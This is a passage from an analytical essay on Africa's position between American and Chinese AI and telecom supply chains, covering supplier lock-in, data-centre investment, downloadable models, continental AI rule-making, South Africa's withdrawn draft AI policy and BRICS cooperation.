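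Lock-in is more specific to the supplier. Operators usually run their first 5G service on top of their 4G network, and radios from one maker work together most easily, so the company that built the 4G network has an advantage in competing to supply 5G. Switching suppliers also costs more once engineers have been trained on the existing equipment. At the same webinar, the journalist Emeka Umejei said that Africans were buying Chinese technology because it was cheap and available, and could face trouble later if the Chinese and American systems split completely.

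In June 2021, President Macky Sall of Senegal ordered all state data moved from foreign servers to a new national data centre. Abimbola and colleagues cite the order as a step towards digital sovereignty, but don't mention that a Chinese loan had paid for the centre and that Huawei had equipped it. The move replaced Senegal's dependence on foreign servers with dependence on Huawei to maintain and expand the centre's equipment.

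*Beyond the Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, likewise argues that South Africa relies on China for finance, digital infrastructure and even governance standards. It partly blames the United States, whose tariffs and retreat from Africa have left South Africa with fewer alternatives. This is also a problem for Ndzendze's position, because a country can deal with every supplier only if it has more than one to choose from.

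### American chips in African data centres

American technology is not necessarily the safer choice, because Washington can cut off the supply. A single US government order ended Google's supply to Huawei, and African companies now building AI data centres rely on American suppliers at least as heavily as Huawei relied on Google.

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is the most prominent. It presents its Cape Town centre as a way for African businesses to use powerful chips while keeping their data on the continent. By November 2026 the site was running at full capacity, and the company was seeking up to $1 billion for Nvidia chips from investors in the United States and the Middle East, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Popa (2026) in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*. The wider plan is for 12,000 Nvidia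 chips in five countries at a cost of $720 million, or $60,000 a chip, according to *Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). Cassava also hosts Nvidia's Nemotron models, which it announced in October (*Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*).

Cassava, an African company, owns the building, while an American company supplies the chips and some of the software. This is still better than renting everything from an American cloud company, which can close an account overnight. If the United States restricts exports, the chips already in Cape Town will keep working, but Cassava would lose the next shipment, which it would badly need if its data centre were full.

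Local ownership doesn't guarantee a public benefit either. In *The grid inside the grid*, Awonusi (2026) warns that electricity deals for the new data centres may create "private power islands" within public grids. A ministry could then claim to have sovereign AI while the surrounding suburbs had power cuts.

The American campaign has moved from Huawei's 5G to the whole AI supply chain. In December 2025, Washington launched Pax Silica, a pact on chips, energy and minerals. By August 2026 it had 24 signatories, none of them African, according to TechCentral's *South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested* (2026). Waico, a rival Chinese-led organisation, has 29 founders, about ten of them African, including South Africa. An American official told Reuters, "You can't have it both ways," and Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) describes a draft American letter warning 35 partner countries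 that they can't join Waico too.

This is the choice Ndzendze said African states should not have to make. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, takes a similar position, saying that the country isn't choosing sides and that neutrality lets it consider every offer. He indicated that Pretoria had received no invitation to Pax Silica, so it has not turned down membership to stay neutral. If neutrality does hurt South Africa, it will be because chips and mineral-processing deals go to other countries.

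### Who can afford to bargain

The most developed version of Ndzendze's position is in Bagwandeen's *How Should African Countries Respond to the Re-Emergence of Techno-Geopolitics?*, a study of Kenya's 5G network. She argues that African states should practise technological non-alignment and, where they can, divide the work among several vendors. A government then has a fallback if one supplier fails or falls under sanctions, and can use one vendor's price to negotiate with the others. The condition "where they can" is important because several vendors will compete for Kenya, but a small, poor country may struggle to attract a second bid.

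Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, reports that American strategists see Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as "swing states" that could adopt American or Chinese AI. The large projects of 2026 are in many of the same countries. Whitehead (2026), in *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*, describes Egypt seeking several infrastructure partners at once, and Whitehead's *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (2026) covers a planned 500-megawatt site near Casablanca. MTN, Africa's largest mobile operator, plans its AI centres in South Africa and Nigeria.

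Even the swing states have received little from the American government. As of June 2026, Munga found no structured partnership on AI between the United States and Africa, although Washington had signed technology deals with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. China pledged Africa $50 billion in 2024, part of it for twenty digital infrastructure projects. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, cites a 2024 estimate that Chinese firms were financing ten times as much new power capacity in Africa as the United States, and in fifteen countries rather than three. New power capacity may matter more to a data centre than a discount on servers. American companies are more active than their government, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all investing on the continent.

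Since Ndzendze wrote, the Gulf has become another source of money. The United Arab Emirates has announced $1 billion for AI in Africa and signed a separate $1 billion agreement with Ghana, which is not on the list of swing states. MTN's partner is an investor based in the Emirates. Popa adds that Gulf investors may want to spread their risk after data centres at home became targets in the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States. Okolo favours diversification because more bidders should help African negotiators, but she points out that the Emirates have supplied weapons and money to autocrats and paramilitaries, particularly in Sudan, Libya and Ethiopia.

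### Models that anyone can download

Small countries have the most freedom with AI models, because they can download them without outbidding anyone. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a free chatbot and publishes its models for others to run and alter. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The range is rough, because Microsoft is a competitor and derives its figures from its own products' data. Microsoft attributes the higher use to DeepSeek's price, since many Africans have no credit card for a Western subscription, and to Huawei's promotion of the service. According to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), DeepSeek also did well in many places where it was the default chatbot on Chinese phones. In 2020,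 Ndzendze had wanted African developers to fill that default slot.

The chatbot's popularity is a poor measure of independence, however. Someone who types a question into DeepSeek's app sends it to servers in China, just as a ChatGPT user sends it to an American company. A hospital that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines sends nothing to either. The Kenyan computer scientist Lawrence Nderu stresses this advantage in China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa*. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in publishing such praise, but the technical point is correct. A downloaded model still carries whatever its maker trained into it, including Chinese censorship of political subjects, though the new owner can test for that and retrain it.

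The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested in March 2025 that African developers could adapt DeepSeek's R1 model to Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. A Ugandan team has since adapted Qwen 3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to Ugandan languages. The team's two Sunflower models, described in *Sunflower* (2025), translated 24 of the 31 languages spoken in Uganda more accurately than any earlier system. The team acknowledges that the models still invent facts, and is less sure of them on tasks other than translation. Uganda is not one of Washington's swing states, and its developers did not need a treaty with Beijing to build on Chinese work. They did need chips for training, which they get from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

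## Who writes the rules for AI, and what African states and BRICS should do

Ndzendze expects the countries that build AI to write its rules. In their chapter on hegemony (the dominance of one state over the rest), Ndzendze and Marwala predict that AI standards and ethics will come from "early adopters, and more likely originators". A standard might specify how a camera's software describes a face, or how two companies' systems exchange data. Once buyers expect products to follow a standard, latecomers have to redesign theirs or buy from the companies that wrote it.

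Their evidence is that the states with AI technology and many AI patents also publish AI policies. They cite the five ethical principles the Pentagon announced for military AI in 2020, and China's plan to take the lead on AI laws and ethics by 2025. These examples show that powerful states write rules for themselves, but they don't show that anyone else has to follow them. The European Union also complicates the prediction. It proposed its AI Act in April 2021, although few of the leading AI companies are European. A large market can still give a region influence over AI it doesn't own, because foreign developers who want European customers have reason to comply.

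In January 2021, Ndzendze was worried about the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that develops global standards for communications technology. He wrote in the Mail & Guardian, citing an analysis in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that China had become the principal funder as the United States retreated from the UN, and had gained leverage over the ITU as a result. Some feared that the internet would break up into incompatible networks, a "splinternet".

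The claim about funding is doubtful, because the United States has long been one of the ITU's largest contributors. China had influence in other ways. Houlin Zhao, who is Chinese, was secretary-general until the end of 2022, and Chinese companies were active in drafting standards. The members chose an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed him.

African governments make up more than a quarter of the ITU's members, so they are not formally excluded. But ITU standards are voluntary, and company engineers do much of the drafting in specialist groups. A government that sends one diplomat to a meeting full of Huawei engineers has little influence, even though it can vote.

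In 2021, Ndzendze proposed that all states together make universal norms on transparency, digital human rights, security and the use of technology in war. He thought this would need an American government that others trusted, since the United States had a reputation for flouting global standards or inventing its own.

### Rival communities and the states between them

Ndzendze and Marwala are less hopeful in their 2023 book. They draw on the English School, a theory that distinguishes an international system, in which states only have to take account of each other, from an international society, in which they also accept common rules. They see separate "AI communities" forming, with the United States seeking exclusive cooperation among its allies while China and Russia build their own realms. They compare the "hundreds of states" in between to the non-aligned countries of the Cold War. The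 comparison is a good one, although the world has fewer than two hundred states in total. The American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led Waico look much like the communities they describe, though about ten African governments have helped to found Waico.

African states have no equivalent of the Non-Aligned Movement through which to take common positions on AI, and until recently few of them took part in the main negotiations. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Only three African states, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023.

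Attendance has improved since then. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which must be geographically balanced, and an annual dialogue open to every member. South Africa used its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to set up a task force on AI and data governance, as the South African Presidency announced. In 2026 more than eighty countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whose objectives include wider access to computing power. Marwala has been rector of the United Nations University since 2023.

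Sceptics doubt that taking part in AI negotiations gives states much influence if they don't own the hardware. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), reports that fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South. It argues that authority over AI rests with those who own the infrastructure, and that none of the recent declarations has added "a chip fabricator or a megawatt". This is close to Ndzendze and Marwala's prediction about originators, and the European example counts against both. Ownership matters for decisions such as who may buy chips or who loses access to a cloud service, but a government can still decide what a company may do with its citizens' medical records, wherever the servers are.

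The Jordan Times' *Ubuntu of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the recommendations experts sent to South Africa's G20 presidency for stopping at inclusion and access and ignoring the prospect of highly advanced AI. The same is largely true of Ndzendze's proposals for Africa. He warns about autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, but his advice to African governments is mostly about trade, investment and harmonised law. If advanced systems endanger everyone, African states also have a reason to seek a say in how American and Chinese companies test them.

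### An African agenda in three levels

Ndzendze co-wrote his fullest policy proposal with Abimbola and other colleagues. They reviewed African countries' digital agendas, meaning each country's aims and methods for using digital technology, and found that only a handful had none. Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Senegal had separate digital strategies. Gambia, Namibia and Gabon put their aims in national development plans, while Ghana and Zambia spread theirs across several documents. Most governments wanted much the same things, including better networks, online public services and more e-commerce, which the authors took as a sign of an emerging African agenda.

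The plans share similar goals but don't amount to a common policy, and some had little effect. Gambia's plan for 2018 to 2021 aimed to raise the share of people who use the internet daily from 20% to 90%, but it had reached only 23.7% by January 2021. Almost every plan mentioned cybersecurity, yet most countries had no cybersecurity strategy or data protection law.

The authors propose to build policy from the bottom up:

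1. Within each country, a range of groups, including businesses, help the government write the national agenda.
2. African states harmonise these agendas as far as they can.
3. Foreign governments and multinational companies follow the resulting framework.

They argue that the process should stay under African control because imported rules lead to diverging standards and stifle innovation, and because governments abandon rules they didn't write. They add that rules made for local conditions are more likely to work.

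They also expect four benefits from acting as a continent. Settling digital rules in the negotiations for the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) would avoid the cost of doing so later and make it easier for countries to share regional data centres. Harmonised rules would attract companies that want a large market. A common approach to taxing digital services would stop governments from undercutting each other. A continental standard on human rights would help hold governments and foreign companies to account.

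The tax argument is the most convincing. Ndzendze and Marwala note in their book that technology companies can play states off against one another. Abimbola and colleagues list Kenya, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe among the countries that already taxed digital services in 2021. A company can threaten to leave one of these countries for its neighbour, but the threat has no force if the neighbour charges the same tax.

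The human rights argument is weaker because of who would write the standard. Uganda taxed social media use, which was widely seen as an attempt to hinder activists and opposition parties. The authors use Uganda to argue for a continental approach to taxation. But a government that imposes such a tax would also have a vote on the continental rules, and might reject any that restrained it.

The third level has the largest gap, because Abimbola and colleagues don't explain why Microsoft or Huawei would follow an African framework. The EU can make companies comply because losing European customers would be expensive. Africa has more than three times as many people as the EU, but its economy is about a seventh the size, and no single African country could make a comparable threat. This is a good argument for the second level, since whatever bargaining power Africans have as customers depends on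 governments using it together.

### Strategies, laws and the free trade area

In a March 2023 Mail & Guardian article on AI and global dynamics, Ndzendze and his colleagues in the research unit complain of Africa's "policy disconnect, sluggishness and aloofness" and write that the AfCFTA needs a common tool for AI. They don't say why a free trade area needs one, but different national rules could make it harder to sell AI products across borders. For example, a Kenyan company that sells software for deciding who gets a loan may have to rebuild it for Ghana if the rules there differ on personal data and on who is liable for a wrong decision. Large foreign companies can afford to do that more easily than African start-ups can.

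The article says that few African countries had "enacted AI laws" and lists Botswana, Egypt, Mauritius, Tunisia and Zambia, but it names no statute for any of them. Egypt had a national strategy, as Ndzendze and his APRI co-authors wrote in 2021. They also called Egypt the only African country with one, although Mauritius had published an AI strategy in 2018. A strategy states what a government hopes to do, and citizens usually can't enforce it in court. If the list counts strategies as laws, Africa had even less AI law in 2023 than the article suggests. That strengthens the article's complaint but makes the five countries poor models for the rest.

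The African Union (AU) has since adopted much of what the article recommended, on paper. Its leaders adopted a protocol on digital trade for the AfCFTA in February 2024, and the AU endorsed a continental AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 that July. The strategy doesn't bind member states, which have to write and pay for their own policies, and the protocol will bind only those that ratify it. In effect, the AU has begun with the second of the brief's three levels while many members are still working on the first.

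Electricity has been another obstacle. SAIIA notes that the AU strategy emphasises Indigenous solutions, but that Kenya put a billion-dollar data centre on hold in May 2026 because it would have needed a third of the country's generating capacity. Common rules can't help with that, though a shared regional data centre in a country with spare power might.

One objection to continental rules is that they take too long and nobody enforces them. The AU adopted its convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, after fifteen countries had ratified it. After a similar delay, rules for AI would cover systems that companies had long since replaced. Ndzendze's texts contain two replies. Abimbola and colleagues argue that putting off common rules would be worse, because each country would build its own system in the meantime. They also expect governments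 to follow rules they helped to write, which would make weak enforcement less damaging.

The second reply is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article's call for African governments to make policy as fast as the technology changes, because consulting widely in dozens of countries and then harmonising the results is slow. Governments could first agree on a short common set of rules for, say, data transfers and liability, and develop the fuller national agendas later, but Ndzendze and his co-authors don't propose this order.

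### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa should find the first level easier than most, since it has strong universities and much of the continent's AI industry. In the spring of 2026, its cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment. The draft proposed a national AI commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. Comments were due by 10 June, but the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. At least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. According to SAIIA, his department had used generative AI to draft the policy without checking the output. Malatsi conceded that this was not "a mere technical issue" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

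This complicates the argument that home-grown rules will suit local conditions, because local authorship helps only if the authors know those conditions and do the work. South African officials produced the draft and the cabinet approved it, but nobody involved had checked the references.

The replacement is moving slowly. The cabinet endorsed the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). In September, Malatsi promised a new draft by March, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, wrote that this was months later than the government had first promised and that public comment would come only after the text reached cabinet. Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI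 Policy Redraft*, reports that in late November the officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it, and that members began to consider a dedicated AI act instead.

South Africa therefore has no national AI policy almost four years after the article that accused African governments of sluggishness. It is sensible to take time to correct a bad draft, but harder to defend excluding MPs and the public until cabinet has the text. Abimbola and colleagues had already criticised African governments for involving too few people in their digital plans.

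Some economists would see little harm in the delay, because early regulation may drive investors away. Ndzendze and Marwala partly agree. Their table comparing political systems lists restrictions on data collection and experimentation as a setback for democracies, and looser privacy rules as an advantage for authoritarian states. But it also lists an "incoherent, unpredictable environment" as the setback of hybrid regimes, which combine democratic and authoritarian features. Investors may prefer strict, stable rules to loose ones that might change. Abimbola and colleagues add that shared rules across many countries would make the continent more attractive to investors.

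Neither text tests these claims. Ndzendze and Marwala's study of foreign investment measured technological readiness but didn't include regulation. Recent cases suggest that regulation is rarely the main consideration. Cassava filled its Cape Town data centre while South Africa had no AI policy, and Kenya's billion-dollar project stalled over electricity.

### What BRICS can offer

South Africa also seeks influence through BRICS, whose members now include Egypt and Ethiopia and whose partner countries include Nigeria and Uganda. Ndzendze has written a good deal about BRICS, but he has no known position on what the group should do about AI, and none of the works on his University of Johannesburg staff page sets one out.

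Ndzendze's closest work on this subject is *BRICS Countries’ Competitiveness in the 4IR* (2022), which compares three World Economic Forum indicators with foreign investment in the five original members from 2011 to 2017. South Africa had the strongest correlations, for the availability of the latest technology and the capacity for innovation. The correlation for innovation was 0.379 in Brazil and 0.180 in Russia. Investment did not rise with government purchases of advanced technology in any of the five countries. Seven years of data are too few for firm conclusions, and Ndzendze concedes that the links may be spurious because BRICS countries increasingly send investment abroad. The chapter ends by discussing prospects for closer economic integration, but its abstract does not mention common rules for technology.

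Ndzendze is wary of expecting too much from BRICS. The publisher's summary of *The BRICS Order* (2021), which he edited with David Monyae, describes the countries as "not a formal alliance" and stresses their internal divisions. According to Khambule's (2022) review of the book, Ndzendze and Monyae examine the rivalry between India and China in one chapter and link the group's survival to the other members' political and economic ties with those two countries. In a chapter of his own, Ndzendze argues that Brazil, India and South Africa won democracy through their own struggles, often against Western support for their rulers. The other two members at the time, China and Russia, aren't democracies, so shared political values can't be relied on to hold the group together.

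In the September 2023 Mail & Guardian article *Despite e-focus, Brics has no effect on stock markets*, Thando Mncwango and Ndzendze compared an index of South African shares before and after several BRICS summits and found no significant response. At the 2023 summit in Johannesburg, the index fell from 3,816.83 to 3,792.01 as the meeting began and stood at 3,843.80 after it ended. They suggest that the market lacks faith in BRICS, and add that South Africa's trade deficit with the other members had quadrupled since it joined in 2010.

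The trade figures are a better reason for doubt than the share prices, which are weak evidence. Investors know the date of a summit months ahead, so prices may already reflect what they expect from it. Mncwango and Ndzendze also don't compare the index with those of similar countries, which would help to separate the summit's effect from that of other events that week. And an agreement on AI rules could matter a great deal without moving South African shares.

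In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement calling for an inclusive and representative global framework for AI governance, as Moyo (2025) reports in *BRICS leaders call for inclusive access to AI*. Ndzendze had asked for much the same in 2021, when he called for all states to take part in making the norms. But the leaders also reaffirmed each country's sovereign right to govern AI according to its own priorities and laws, as Jordaan (2025) reports in *SA's role in reshaping global governance*. This is in tension with Ndzendze's universal norms on transparency and digital human rights, because China can support the statement and still keep the firewall he criticised.

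APRI's *The role of artificial intelligence in fostering multifaceted cooperation among BRICS nations*, part of a series Ndzendze co-edited, recommends common ethical and regulatory frameworks for the group. It also describes how much the members' approaches differ. Brazil's proposed law stresses fundamental rights, while China's plan serves the state's priorities of control and surveillance. The members are nonetheless working together on facial recognition, where they would find it especially hard to agree on a common ethical code.

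SAIIA considers a common rulebook unrealistic and recommends collective bargaining instead. BRICS members could use their New Development Bank to finance shared computing power and could negotiate together for chips. This fits Monyae and Ndzendze's book, which sees BRICS as a loose group of countries that cooperate when their interests coincide. But China makes its own AI chips, so it would be selling to the other members rather than buying alongside them.
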